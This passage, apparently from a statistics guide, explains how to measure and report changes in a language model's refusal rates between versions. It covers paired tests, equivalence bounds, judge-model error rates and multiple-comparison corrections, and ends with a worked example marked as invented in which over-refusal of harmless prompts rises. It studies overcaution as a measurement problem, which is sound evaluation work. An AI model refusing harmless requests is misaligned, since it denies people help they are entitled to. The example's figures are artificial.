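| n, K and the source of the prompts | They determine the precision and which requests the claim covers |
| The average paired change, with its interval | Readers can't work it out from two separate rates |
| The equivalence bound or minimum detectable change, if the test found no difference | A small test can miss a large change |
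| The prompts that moved most | Opposite changes can cancel in the average |
| Temperature, system prompt, reasoning setting, interface and dates | Any of these can change the refusal rate without an update |
| The judge's exact version and instructions, and its error rates on each model version | Unequal errors can look like a change in the model |
| The rule for partial answers, and the result under the opposite rule | An update may turn refusals into partial answers |
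| The planned stopping rule and number of looks | An ordinary p-value is too small after peeking |
| The number of categories tested and the correction used | Some categories will seem to change by chance |

When a test finds no difference, the equivalence bound in the fourth row is more useful than the minimum detectable change in the same row, because it uses the observed data and not just the size of change the test was designed to detect.

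The prompts whose refusal rates changed most need a second test before the evaluator publishes their individual rates. If 20 prompts have refusal probabilities near 0.5 and each gets ten repeats per version, the measured rate for at least one of them will typically change by 40 to 50 percentage points even if the model hasn't changed. New repeats of those prompts will show which large changes were real.

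The most useful attachment is a table showing how many times each prompt was run on each model version and how many of those runs ended in refusal. Other researchers can use it to run a paired test, group related prompts or apply a different correction. If publishing the harmful prompts would be dangerous, or might let later models train on them, the table can identify them by number and category alone.

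The following paragraph reports an invented result:

> The evaluators compared versions 1 and 2 of a model on 400 harmless and 400 harmful prompts, drawn at random from a larger pool, and sent each prompt ten times to each version. They ran the test through the API from 12 to 14 October 2026, alternating between versions, at temperature 1.0 with reasoning on and no system prompt. They chose the sample size in advance, to detect a two-point change in over-refusal with 80% power, and analysed the data once, at the end. Over-refusal rose from 5.9% to 8.4%, a paired change of 2.5 points (95% interval 1.2 to 3.8). Sixteen prompts accounted for nearly all of the rise. Fourteen of them were about medication, the only one of 20 categories with a significant change after the Holm correction. Refusals of harmful prompts went from 98.1% to 97.9%, a change of −0.2 points (90% interval −0.8 to 0.4), which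 is within the one-point margin set in advance. Partial answers counted as answers, and counting them as refusals would make the rise in over-refusal 2.7 points. One judge model labelled every response under the same instructions. Human raters, who did not know which version they were reading, checked one response from each version to 300 of the harmless prompts. They found the judge had wrongly marked 2 of version 1's answers and 3 of version 2's as refusals, and had missed no refusals. Correcting for these errors makes the rise 2.2 points (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). The judge made no errors on a similar sample of 300 harmful prompts, but that sample cannot rule out an error rate of up to 1% for either version, so the result for harmful prompts applies only to refusals as this judge labels them.
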